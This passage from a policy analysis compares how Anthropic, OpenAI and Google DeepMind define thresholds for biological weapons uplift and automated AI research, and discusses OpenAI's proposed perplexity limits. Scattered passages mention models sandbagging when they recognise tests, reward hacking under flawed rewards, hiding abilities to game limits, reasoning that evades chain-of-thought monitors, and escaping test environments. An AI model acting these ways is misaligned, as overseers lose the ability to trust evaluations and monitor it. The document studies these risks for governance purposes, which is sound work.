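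## Biological weapons thresholds that agree in words but not in tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for biological weapons, whereas not all three have one for cyber attacks. The lower ends of their scales describe much the same danger, a model that gives serious help to people with limited expertise. But for biological weapons they have no equivalent of AISI's practice network, a test that an outside body could run in the same way on every company's model.

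The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, compared six members' frameworks in its *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds. It found that their thresholds were slight variations on one question, whether the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum conceded that nobody had defined "significant", so each developer still decides how much help crosses the threshold.

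### Three wordings side by side

The current biological weapons thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ on who receives the model's help, what the model is compared with, and how much harm counts.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower level:** who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
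| Baseline | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Severity | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Known biological or chemical threats, no scale stated | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| **Upper level:** who gets help | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | An expert, or nobody (the system works alone) | No upper level |
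| Baseline | The best AI models of 2023 | None stated | |
| Severity | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | A highly dangerous novel threat, or any regulated or novel one if the system works alone | |

The actors at the lower level overlap less than they seem to. Google DeepMind defines them by their resources, while the other two define them by their training, so a doctoral student in virology with no money fits Google DeepMind's description but is too expert for OpenAI's. In the Forum's comparison, Microsoft called someone with a science education "medium-skilled", while Anthropic gives a science degree as its example of a basic background.

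The companies also do not specify how many people a model has to help. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI's lower level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the expected-harm formula, that is a ten-thousandfold difference in the chance of success.

It is no clearer how severe the harm must be. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's law applies to incidents with more than 50 deaths, which is orders of magnitude below the mass-casualty scenarios they model. A threshold set at the scale the companies have in mind would therefore be too high to cover some incidents that the law covers.

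### A rewritten upper level

OpenAI's upper level has two alternative conditions, and a system meets the second if it can produce a known, regulated agent without human help. Anthropic's upper level covers only novel weapons. Google DeepMind has no comparable upper level, since the level it added in April 2026 is below its existing one.

Anthropic has also had trouble applying its own wording. Until May 2026, its upper threshold described a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it acknowledged that, read very literally, the wording about significant help to such teams applied to this model and "many models already". It said this reading did not match the risks the policy was about.

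On 26 May Anthropic revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". To meet it, a model now has to substitute for scarce specialists, of whom Anthropic supposes there may be a few hundred in the world. Anthropic also lowered its severity bar, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it.

In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell below the new threshold, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the phrase it had removed a few weeks earlier.

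The new wording is probably better, because "significant help" could describe a good literature search, while a shortage of specialists is a real obstacle that a model might remove. Anthropic's practice also became stricter as its wording became more permissive. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched the general-access version of the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Still, Anthropic redrew a threshold after finding that its models met it. Under a common floor, somebody outside the company would have to approve such a change.

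### Safeguards without definitive evidence

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High level in biology, but treated the model as High as a precaution. It also treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026. Anthropic had applied its lower threshold to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, also as a precaution. Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and concluded that the model had not reached the company's level.

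The decisions that Anterola and colleagues collected are hard to compare. Gemini 3 Pro may have been less useful for weapons work than GPT-5, or Google DeepMind may have required more proof or more harm. We can't tell which from the wording of the thresholds.

OpenAI's governance framework describes the precautionary approach in general terms. The company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic does much the same. More than a year after Opus 4, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 still calls it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the lower threshold, and the company assumes that it does. It adds that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

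This makes sense for safety, since a false alarm causes some inconvenience and a miss could kill many people. But because the trigger in practice is a company's failure to rule the danger out, companies would need to agree on how much evidence is enough to rule it out. The shared wording does not specify this, so a company that accepts weak evidence of safety can use the same wording as its rivals and never add a safeguard.

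Treating a model as dangerous also helps only if the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biological filters did not run on contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had classified its models cautiously throughout that period.

### What uplift trials have measured

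An uplift trial is the most direct way to test the lower threshold. Researchers give one group access to the model and another only the baseline tools, and experts grade both groups' work. Anterola and colleagues report that participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as its signal. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors.

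These results are weak evidence of a steady approach to the line followed by a retreat, because the samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. In an invented example, each group has ten people, the average scores are 30 without the model and 59 with it, and the standard deviation is 15 in both groups. The ratio is then 1.97, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.8. With the same spread, each group would need roughly 140 people to distinguish a result of 1.82 from 2.

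A ratio has another weakness if the score has a maximum. When people without the model already earn more than half the marks, no model can double their score, however capable it is. The ratio would then depend partly on how hard the task was and how good the control group's tools were. Anterola and colleagues add that a model may recognise that it is being tested and perform below its ability, which could explain the lower result for Opus 4.6.

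The signal did not determine Anthropic's decisions in any case. The company put safeguards on Opus 4 at 1.82 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold.

For later models, the published evidence is mostly ratings. Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic reported that no single plan was judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and OpenAI described the biological uplift from GPT-5.5 as "modest".

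In September, Anthropic had experts rate Mythos 5.1's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, but the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, which is a large part of the case that Mythos 5.1 falls below the upper threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that this judgment may rest on fewer than ten experts. Since one of the three chemists disagreed so sharply with the other two, a different panel could plausibly have given different ratings.

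Another exercise from the same release suggests the opposite. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored marginally higher, but graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that generalists largely overcame the expertise gap in this scenario. The exercise was defensive and had only five teams, so it is weak evidence about weapons, but it is directly relevant to whether a model can replace a scarce specialist.

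### Amazon's attempt at comparable trials

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, explain why such trials don't form a common body of evidence. Researchers define non-experts differently, cover different stages of an attack, give the control group different tools, and use different scoring and decision rules. The Amazon-led team proposes setting all of these before a study starts. For biology, participants must have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but not completed a degree in the field. The scenario must involve an attack intended to cause 100 or more casualties.

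The researchers then ran a trial with three groups. The first planned without the model on day one and revised its plans with the model on day two. The second never had the model and used ordinary internet search, while the third had the model from the start. This design separates how much the model helps people create a plan from how much it helps them improve one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

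Graders sometimes rated the model's instructions as equivalent to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's threshold covers radiological weapons, while the current thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI cover only chemical and biological ones. The finding could therefore count towards Google DeepMind's threshold but not the other two.

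The decision rule matters at least as much. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and of meaningful size. If a small trial gave an unclear result, the model would fall below the threshold under their rule but above it under OpenAI's precautionary practice. They also cite an earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, which assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a language model available in summer 2023. RAND found no significant difference (p = 0.64), but with so few teams this is far from proof that there was none. Two companies could agree on every detail of a trial and still classify the same model differently if they disagreed on who bears the burden of proof.

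### Fixed and moving baselines

OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, before today's chatbots. In the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum compared, Amazon and Meta used whatever research and tools are publicly available now. That baseline moves over time, so it measures marginal risk at the time of release.

The Forum describes the objection to this as a "shifting goalpost". As public tools improve, each new model may seem to add little even as absolute capabilities become dangerous. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the previous one, and a company considers a 50% rise significant. After four models the chance has more than doubled (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), but no model has crossed the threshold. Measured against the original baseline, the third model would have crossed it, with a rise of 73%.

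Defenders of marginal comparisons reply, as companies do about their rivals, that withholding a model barely hinders an attacker who can use an equally capable one, and deprives legitimate researchers of something useful. The Forum warns that a fixed baseline may also be too inflexible as risks in the wider world change. Once every leading model has passed the baseline, it can no longer be used to distinguish between them.

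Google DeepMind uses both kinds of comparison. Its threshold has a fixed baseline, but it may consider rivals' models when deciding whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. It states that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It can apply similar reasoning to the security of its model weights. A model that crosses the threshold may therefore get weaker safeguards if competitors' safeguards are weak.

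The marginal argument is much weaker as an objection to a common floor than as a guide for one company, because it treats competitors' behaviour as fixed, and a floor exists to change that behaviour. The argument would keep some force, since nobody can recall downloadable weights and some developers might stay outside the agreement. The shared trigger could sensibly use a fixed baseline, with a scheduled review, and allow marginal comparisons only with models the agreement cannot reach.

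### Why there is no biological floor yet

Anterola and colleagues proposed a floor for cyber attacks but declined to set one for biology. They could not find a test that several companies accepted, that represented the whole path from planning to attack, and on which models were not already scoring near the maximum.

| Test | Still separates leading models? | Accepted across companies? | Coverage |
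|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | No | Yes | Planning |
| TroubleshootingBench | Yes | OpenAI only | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| Anthropic's uplift trials | Does not apply | Anthropic only | Nearly the whole path |

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closest to a shared test. Experts average about 22% on it, GPT-5.5 scored about 52%, and Mythos 5.1 reached 58% on an updated version. But beating the expert average can't serve as the trigger, because GPT-4o had already done so in 2024, scoring around 30%, and OpenAI placed that model below High.

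Anterola and colleagues write that only Anthropic had run uplift trials, but Amazon published its own the same month. Amazon's participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work, so the study doesn't fill the gap in laboratory evidence.

The difficulty goes deeper than a missing test, because an attack requires success at several stages in a row. With a chance *p* of passing each stage, given success at the earlier ones, the overall chance is the product:

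*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Existing tests mostly measure knowledge used in the early stages of an attack. Anterola and colleagues think physical obstacles and the need for hands-on skill hold attackers back later, so they would count only uplift at the later stages towards a floor. They argue that early gains leave the overall chance of success unchanged.

Their own formula doesn't quite support this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of sound planning, a 2% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10% chance of carrying out the release. The overall chance is 1 in 1,000. A model that makes sound planning certain raises it to 1 in 500, which is still small but doubles the expected harm. Help with planning adds little risk only if attackers would probably have planned well anyway. If their chance of sound planning were already 95%, making it certain would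 raise the overall chance by only about a twentieth. To tell which case applies, a regulator would need estimates for each stage, and Anterola and colleagues found no set of estimates that several companies accept. They also warn that laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are making the later stages easier, so the estimates would need regular updating.

Cyber researchers can correct such estimates using breach reports and records of known flaws, but there is almost no record of sophisticated modern biological attacks. The number of attempts is close to zero, no one has measured the chance of an attacker completing the whole path, and the casualties are hypothetical. The baseline therefore has to come from experts' judgments about what an imaginary attacker could do.

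Anterola and colleagues therefore describe how a floor might work once those judgments exist. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, with ranges, and a simulation would combine the estimates many times. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, perhaps Anthropic's 2. With that ratio, a model would trigger the floor if it more than doubled the chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulation runs. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, because wider disagreement among experts will usually make the floor more likely to apply.

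A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI, working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the EU AI Act, is investigating how to standardise such judgments. SaferAI is responsible for the risk modelling. RAND has already run a trial with a control group, Anthropic has tested most of the path, and cyber researchers have collected estimates stage by stage. Nobody has yet combined these methods in one biological exercise that several companies accept. A common protocol would make the companies' estimates comparable, though Anterola and colleagues caution that no method can validate them against attacks that have never happened.

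## Automated AI research and the search for one measure of progress

The danger of automated AI research is that AI systems take over so much of the work of building their successors that progress becomes much faster. Cyber and biological thresholds start with an attacker, but nobody is attempting an attack when a model helps its developer train the next one, so the expected-harm formula can't handle this danger.

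Anterola and colleagues expect automated AI research to cause harm indirectly. Faster progress would worsen every kind of misuse, since defences built for one generation of models would soon face a stronger one. It might also make new models harder to understand, and so harder to control. The researchers have no precedent for estimating these effects, so they measure the speed of progress instead. The companies' own thresholds are based on much the same measure.

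### Three definitions of acceleration

Anthropic's threshold, as worded in April 2026, applies when AI progress reaches twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, which Anthropic explains as two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling.

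OpenAI's threshold applies when a model produces a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The company gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must also be sustainable "for several months". Google DeepMind's threshold applies when using a model in AI development has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, but the company doesn't give a number.

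The companies use different baselines here too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare progress with past progress, which is measurable. Anthropic compares it with the progress that would have happened without AI's help, which nobody can observe once AI is helping.

### Five times the trend for three months

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor: a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. This is OpenAI's wording with "several months" read as three. They argue that it matches Anthropic's threshold if one counts only the progress gained beyond the trend:

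extra progress = (speed relative to trend − 1) × duration

Three months at five times the normal speed yields 15 months of progress, 12 more than normal. A year at twice the normal speed yields 24 months of progress, which is also 12 more than normal. A company that ran at five times the normal speed for three months and at normal speed for the other nine would also finish the year with 15 + 9 = 24 months of progress, which is Anthropic's two years in one.

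The match assumes that 2024 was a typical year, because OpenAI measures against 2024 alone while earlier versions of Anthropic's policy used 2018 to 2024. It also works in only one direction, because a burst at five times the trend can satisfy Anthropic's threshold, but steady progress at double the trend never reaches OpenAI's.

| Speed relative to trend | Duration | Total progress | Extra progress | Reaches the floor? |
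|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | No |
| 4 times | 12 months | 48 months | 36 months | No |
| 5 times | 2 months | 10 months | 8 months | No |
| 5 times | 3 months | 15 months | 12 months | Yes |

A company could therefore gain three extra years of progress in a single year without triggering the floor. Anterola and colleagues chose the least demanding of the companies' thresholds, reasoning that all three companies have implicitly accepted it. That choice should make the floor easy to agree on, but it also makes it weak. A rule that counted extra progress directly, such as 12 extra months within any year, would also cover the first two rows of the table. It would be stricter than OpenAI's own threshold. Google DeepMind's wording fits either rule, but only because "substantially" could mean almost any number.

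### Testing Claude Mythos Preview against the trend

To apply the floor, an auditor needs a measure of progress that works across several years. Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, the index uses a statistical method called item response theory to place models and benchmarks on the same scale. Researchers can score a model without running every benchmark, and can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. Anterola and colleagues rejected METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, because by May 2026 it included only a few tasks that leading models could not do.

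The test compares a company's new frontier model with one that the same company released at least three months earlier. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days before it, scored 145. For the baseline, the paper takes the rise from Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138), which took 357 days:

new rate: (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

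baseline rate: (138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year

ratio: 43.6 ÷ 16.4 = 2.66

Mythos Preview was well below the floor of 5 and would have needed a score of about 175 to reach it. But both gains were 16 points, so Anthropic had made the same progress in four and a half months that had earlier taken it nearly a year. That is about 7 extra months of progress, compared with the 12 that both the floor and Anthropic's own threshold imply.

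The ratio depends heavily on the baseline, which here rests on two models. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's index mentions a trend of 29 points a year. That figure and the baseline used here may come from different benchmarks or different years, but a baseline of 29 would reduce the ratio for Mythos Preview to 1.5 and raise the floor from about 82 points a year to 145. Anterola and colleagues also want a fixed reference period, because a moving baseline would bring back the shifting goalpost seen with biological weapons.

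Release dates are another weak point. Ideally the measure would use the date a model became available inside the company, but outsiders often know only when it was released. A hypothetical successor to Opus 4.5 that scored 31 points higher after 134 days would have a ratio of 5.2, above the floor. If the company delayed the release by another 60 days, the ratio would drop to 3.6, even though staff could already have been using the model. The paper acknowledges that companies might do this and suggests that external audits may be necessary.

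Benchmarks may also not track useful ability at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that models complete much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts imply. Anterola and colleagues' partial answer is that the index only needs to capture the rate of change in ability, not its level. This would work if benchmarks overstated ability by a constant amount, but Naam thinks the gap is growing. If he is right, the index would also overstate the rate of change.

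### A trigger that comes after the speed-up

The floor can only detect acceleration that has already happened. A new model's score reflects research done before that model existed, so it shows how much its predecessors helped. By the time a score crosses the floor, the company has a stronger model to use for the next round of research. If progress then continued at five times the trend rate, a company that took two months to confirm the result and respond would gain another ten months' worth of progress at the trend rate.

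Anterola and colleagues call the floor "conservative" because of this delay, and argue that all companies should be willing to accept it for that reason. The floor is conservative in that it avoids false alarms, but in terms of safety it is the opposite. A company that wanted time to prepare would need an earlier warning.

The index also doesn't show why progress sped up. To help identify the cause, the paper suggests checking whether models are improving as quickly on tests of AI research and whether the company has increased its computing power. It adds that unusually fast progress might justify precautions whatever the cause, because the risk of misuse grows either way. Taking precautions regardless of cause suits a common rule better, since only someone with access to a company's records can determine the cause.

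Even then the answer may be unclear. METR had extensive access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In its report, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says much of the evidence allowed several interpretations. Anthropic also removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative, to keep it from other developers, so the public has to take METR's published conclusions largely on trust.

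### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed measuring how capable models are, regardless of how quickly they became so. In a post on OpenAI's website on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

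Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers evaluate it on text that they kept out of training, recording the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, and a lower value means better prediction.

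Take a text of four tokens. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%, its log-perplexity is

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 4 = 1.04

The model's perplexity is *e* to the power of 1.04, or about 2.8, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

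Pachocki published OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5 and matched some of them to abilities that appeared at about the same point. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, as in the example.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Not named | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
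| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | The next window | Unknown |

Pachocki thinks that AI could produce a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining methods as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up. A limit on perplexity would apply whether people or AI systems had made the discoveries. Unlike the rate-of-progress floor, it would not require anyone to agree on a baseline trend or prove what caused an acceleration. Developers can also predict a large training run's loss from smaller runs, so they could stop before crossing the limit.

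On 30 November, hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for legislation, OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea in a statement. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) attributes the statement to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. In it, OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Altman also linked the proposal to the companies' recent agreement to develop common standards.

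### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 published models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. A developer would get from 0.76 to the next window in about five or six months at the newer rate and in around three years at the older rate.

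OpenAI would apparently have crossed the five-times floor if it used pretraining loss instead of the benchmark index, but this may reflect the baseline more than automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated human research with more computing power. gw treats this as the default explanation, which others need to disprove. Pachocki similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

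The long flat period before 2026 is a reason to be cautious about the measure. Mowshowitz points out on his blog that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models became far more capable.

### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token even when two models predict equally well. Suppose two models read the same 400-byte passage and each has a total loss of 80. If one company's tokenizer (the program that splits the text) produces 100 tokens and the other's produces 80, the models' log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. That difference is almost as large as OpenAI's improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76.

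This is simple to correct. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes dividing each model's total loss by a common token count. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests reporting bits per byte, which comes to 0.29 for both models in the example. OpenAI's own series may also need correcting. Mowshowitz notes that the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its graph may not account for the change.

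The choice of text is harder to standardise. OpenAI measured its models on its own codebase, so outsiders can't check the figures. Pachocki says he wanted to share the numbers his company relies on most, but concedes code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. By the same reasoning, a rival whose model had seen less code could look weaker than it is. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but says it is possible, since OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data.

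Microsoft has shown that a comparison can work when two companies cooperate. OpenAI let Microsoft use the evaluation text, and the two companies use the same tokenizer. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman calls this access a special case and expects other comparisons to need different datasets. Anthropic published a loss curve on 4 December, but it used its own data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's caution that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

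Pachocki replies that companies could find transferable measures if they agreed to be transparent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) are even less worried. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, they think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. The dataset would have to stay secret, because a company that trained on the text would get a misleadingly good score. But this obstacle looks smaller than the lack of laboratory evidence on biological weapons, since overcoming it requires only a trusted body and some well-chosen text.

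### Gains that come after pretraining

The more serious objection is that perplexity doesn't register what companies do to a model after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this argument as Anthropic's chief science officer. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

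| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points, which would be about 16 months of progress at the baseline rate used for the progress floor. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same effect, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss.

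Pachocki acknowledges this problem, saying that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. But he argues that pretraining creates the underlying abilities and later training draws them out. OpenAI could build reasoning models only because GPT-4 had already become good at reasoning in steps. On this view, a limit on pretraining also limits what later training can achieve. Larsen and colleagues think this limit may already be too loose to help. They find it plausible that a company could turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, and that this system could probably build smarter ones despite the limit.

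Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had raised the general problem almost two years earlier. He warned that laws assumed AI would advance through larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to reasoning. He also cited evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but OpenAI's 2026 results contradict this. A rule that covers only one stage of training, whether pretraining or a later one, can become outdated because companies move their efforts to whichever stage offers the best returns.

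A limit on pretraining would also change those returns. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that companies would push harder on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A model trained with flawed rewards may learn to maximise its score instead of doing the task. Kaplan notes that in Anthropic's recent tests, larger pretrained models scored lower for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. If that pattern is real, a limit that favoured smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning could make AI systems less safe. Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which weakens this evidence.

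### Gaming and stored-up progress

Any company subject to a limit would have a reason to make its model's perplexity look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur. Auditors would notice this trick, but might struggle to detect less obvious changes, such as a new tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token. The published perplexity would not be enough for this. Auditors would also need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to recover abilities that the company had hidden.

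Companies could also keep inventing better training methods while they stayed below the limit. Once the limit rose, or one company broke it, they could use all these methods at once and quickly return to near the original trend. Someone might also steal the methods and pass them to a developer outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict this research as well. They still support the current proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare. They also think companies could amend a weak standard once it existed.

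Kaplan is more doubtful, though he says he is eager to work on shared measures. He would combine benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based inside the companies. He would also make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Because the wait applies to every new model, nobody has to show first that progress has accelerated, so it addresses the progress floor's lateness more directly than a better index would.

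### What a general measure can and cannot replace

Perplexity is most useful for dangers that nobody has listed. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. A cyber or biological threshold can't help with an ability nobody foresaw, and the tests behind it become saturated. Perplexity has remained informative since GPT-2, although Pachocki expects its scale to change. No model can reach zero, because text is never fully predictable, and nobody knows the minimum. If it were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove about a sixth. Limits at equal intervals would therefore not represent equal steps in ability.

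Perplexity also has advantages over a compute threshold. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, some of them far less. A compute threshold does not reflect the efficiency improvements that made this possible, whereas perplexity reflects those that affect pretraining.

But a loss figure does not show which danger has grown. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss values. That is a good reason to be careful at a new low, but not to stop at 0.70 instead of 0.72. Mowshowitz also questions whether falling loss caused the breakthroughs in mathematics, since many things were improving at the same time. According to Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS, a low score does not prove that a model's answers are accurate.

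Perplexity would also barely reflect some of the most effective precautions. If a developer removed dangerous virology from its training data, the biological risk might fall considerably, but the model's loss on computer code would hardly change. The figure would be the same whether the company kept the model for internal use or published its weights.

A general measure is therefore better suited to triggering general safeguards. Protecting model weights, monitoring AI agents inside the company and giving auditors access would help against dangers that no one has identified yet. Deciding when to require filters on biology questions or identity checks for cyber users takes evidence about a model's abilities in those areas. A shared scheme could use perplexity to decide when a model needs a full set of tests and stronger general protection, and use the thresholds for each risk to decide on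 the other safeguards. It would need a separate trigger for improvements made after pretraining, or a model like o3 would not get the extra tests.

Monitoring is the safeguard with the clearest connection to pretraining. Developers currently rely on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to IT之家, Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and says that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He still thinks monitors could catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a test environment, if developers improved the monitors in proportion to the models. Pachocki's example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to this kind of monitoring, but he did not specify how good it would have to be. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits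 Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the proposal also does not specify how the milestone would be measured or who would verify it.

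## Laws that require thresholds but let companies write them

The European Union, California and New York have all written company safety frameworks into law. Each uses a compute threshold to help decide which developers its rules cover, and expects the largest developers to state how they identify dangerous capabilities. None sets the level at which a company must act.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act ties this risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the definition changes as those models improve. To make the definition easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a provider can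 rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

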